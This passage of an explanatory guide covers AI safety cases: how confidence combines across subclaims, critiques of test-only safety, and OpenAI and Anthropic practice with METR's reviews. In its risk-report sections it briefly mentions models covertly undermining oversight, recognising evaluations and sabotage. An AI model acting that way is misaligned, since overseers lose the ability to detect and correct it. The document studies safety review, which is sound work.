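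A probability can appear both inside a claim and as the confidence in that claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this to the difference between a weather forecast and the forecaster's record of being right. The company's limit of 1 campaign in 10 is part of its claim, and 24% is its confidence that the claim is true. The company could be more confident in a weaker claim. For example, the same five campaigns would give good support to the claim that attackers succeed less than nine times in ten, but that claim would not justify releasing the assistant.

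### Related and unrelated subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby earlier proposed two rules, multiplying the confidence in each subclaim and adding up the doubts, but they no longer recommend either for general use. In any large case, both rules make confidence in the top claim very low, and they produce almost the same figure whatever the argument looks like. This happens because they treat every subclaim as one more thing that could go wrong, but a second subclaim may address the same concern in a different way, in which case it should raise confidence.

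The new method therefore begins by identifying how the subclaims of each step relate to one another. They may remove the same concern in different ways, they may divide the concerns between them, or one may cover ground that another already covers. In a fourth case, called cumulative, the old rules are still appropriate. The calculations are elementary and include Fréchet bounds, which limit the probability of a combination of events when it is unknown how the events depend on each other.

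Take two subclaims, each with 80% confidence. The table gives the probability that the parent claim has the support it needs.

| What the parent claim needs | Lowest possible | If the subclaims are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both subclaims | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| At least one of them | 80% | 96% | 100% |

If two independent subclaims each have 80% confidence, confidence in the conclusion is 64% when the argument needs both and 96% when either is enough. In the second case, if the subclaims are likely to fail together, as with safety tests that share a blind spot, the second subclaim adds little or nothing to the 80%.

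The invented company's top claim depends on both of its supporting claims being true. The company has 85% confidence in one and 24% in the other, so its confidence in the top claim is 20% if the two are independent, and between 9% and 24% however they are related.

This calculation also shows a weakness in the company's release rule, which requires 91% confidence in each claim separately. If both claims only just met that limit, confidence in the top claim could be as low as 82%. To ensure 91% for the top claim however the two claims are related, a company needs about 95.5% for each. On the assumed rates, reaching 95.5% takes four failed human campaigns on the repaired assistant instead of three. It would also take 87 additional clean dialogues instead of 38, if the assistant otherwise repeated its earlier results.

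### Do the numbers help?

The main objection to such figures is that they look more exact than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby name two critics, Graydon and Holloway, who hold this view and constructed counterexamples to several earlier methods of quantification. In the well-known case of the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's O-ring seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

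Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, an assessment gave the plan a "fair chance", and decision-makers understood the phrase differently. They also argue that the counterexamples do not affect their new method. They use numbers only after an argument has passed its logical checks, mainly to see which steps the conclusion is sensitive to and where more evidence would be worth gathering.

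This answers the complaint about the arithmetic better than the complaint about the inputs, because the result of combining seven guesses is still a guess, even if the rule for combining them is sound. Barrett and colleagues found it very difficult to obtain credible figures, although they think that trying to produce them improves the case. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case later preferred to report the strength of evidence in words.

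Numbers are most useful when the decision doesn't depend on their exact values. The company's 24% for determined misuse depends on its starting odds, which are a matter of opinion. But only someone who began at least 97% confident in the claim would still be at least 91% confident after seeing two successes in five campaigns. So nearly everyone who accepts the assumed rates of 60% and 10% should agree that the claim falls short. On the ordinary-use branch, a manager who began with 80% confidence would accept the claim and one who began with 50% would not. The two would have to discuss their starting beliefs before they could agree.

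### Safety that comes only from testing

Feakins and colleagues have a more basic complaint. They accept that the tests behind safety cases for advanced AI can be rigorous, but argue that developers have borrowed the name from safety engineering and left out much of the method. A developer typically builds a model, tests it shortly before release and argues that it is safe because the tests found no serious fault. Aircraft engineers also test engines, for example against bird strikes, but they call an aircraft safe mainly because of the series of design decisions that reduced the danger.

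They also find faults in the arguments themselves. In the cyberattack template that Barrett and colleagues used, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack is supported directly by evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Assurance 2.0 tries to close this gap by separating what a test measured from what the result means.

The critics would instead start with hazards, early in development. The developer would identify what could go wrong, assess and control each risk, set an acceptable level of risk, and keep monitoring and revising the case until it withdraws the system. Without this process, they warn, a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the developer already wanted to do. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has also criticised safety cases, arguing that they harm people's reasoning and that developers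 should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development.

Their approach would have begun before the invented assistant's first test. One hazard is a fraudster obtaining a script for impersonating a bank on the telephone. The company would record how it trained the model to refuse such requests, which filter should catch the script if the model writes it, how staff would notice repeated attempts, and who can switch the assistant off. The red-teamers could then attack each control separately. If both successful attacks got past the model and the filter, the engineers would know to repair both controls.

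The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can calculate how much stress an engine blade will take, while AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting a model's behavior from its training method. Good design records would strengthen the assistant's safety case, but it would still depend heavily on tests.

### Safety cases at AI companies

OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to training, before a model is released. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star"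 and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

By the time OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. This partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases begin too late, but reviewers still have to judge whether the arguments are good.

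Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what reviewing a large case involves. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) contains eight claims, several with their own subclaims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them undermine oversight without Anthropic noticing. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because a lack of observed misalignment is reassuring only if Anthropic would have seen it. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Anthropic also grades its claims in words such as "somewhat unlikely", which two readers may understand as differently as "fair chance".

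#### Accepting the conclusion and rejecting the argument

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

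A model might cause no catastrophe because it wouldn't try to, because its developer would stop it, or because it isn't able to. A reviewer can doubt the first two explanations and still accept the conclusion, without contradiction, because of the third. The reviewers' doubt about detection concerns the likelihood ratio. If Anthropic would probably have written much the same report about a riskier model, the report is weak evidence that the risk is low, even if its conclusion is correct.

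The reason for accepting a conclusion affects how long it remains valid. An argument based on a model's limited capability may not hold for the next, more capable model, while good safeguards might still work. If the assistant passed its tests only because it wrote unconvincing scams, the invented company could reasonably release it, but would need a new safety case before upgrading to a model that writes better.

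METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several subclaims weak. Its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks. That is reasonable evidence for a reviewer writing after release, but a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have it yet.

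In November, METR reviewed the section of the August report on AI that speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If METR had given only an overall verdict, readers would not have seen that disagreement.

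#### What readers of a review can check

The terms of a review affect how much it can establish. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Examples that appear only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

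METR had much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but readers could see less of the evidence it relied on. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

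Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge how well the investigators did their work. She does not see verifying safety cases as the most urgent task, because she thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague to prove or disprove.

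Her objection is weaker against a narrow claim that others can test, such as the invented company's limit of 1 campaign in 10. The company should still publish its full record of campaigns, with any working attack instructions removed.

### Reviewing someone else's case

- Write down the top claim, with its users, attacker effort and tolerated rate, before reading the argument. Check that the developer tested the same version and settings that it plans to release.
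- Look for a hazard that none of the subclaims covers.
- For each important piece of evidence, ask how likely the same result would be if the claim were false.
- Find the assumption that supports the most branches, and work out what would remain of the case without it.
- Check who searched for defeaters, and whether the developer answered each one with new evidence or only with new wording.
- If the case contains numbers, recalculate the top figure for subclaims that fail together, and find out which starting beliefs would reverse the decision.
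- Give separate verdicts on the conclusion and the argument. If you accept the conclusion for a reason of your own, state the reason and what would make it expire.
- State what you saw, what the developer withheld, and whether it could veto or edit your review.
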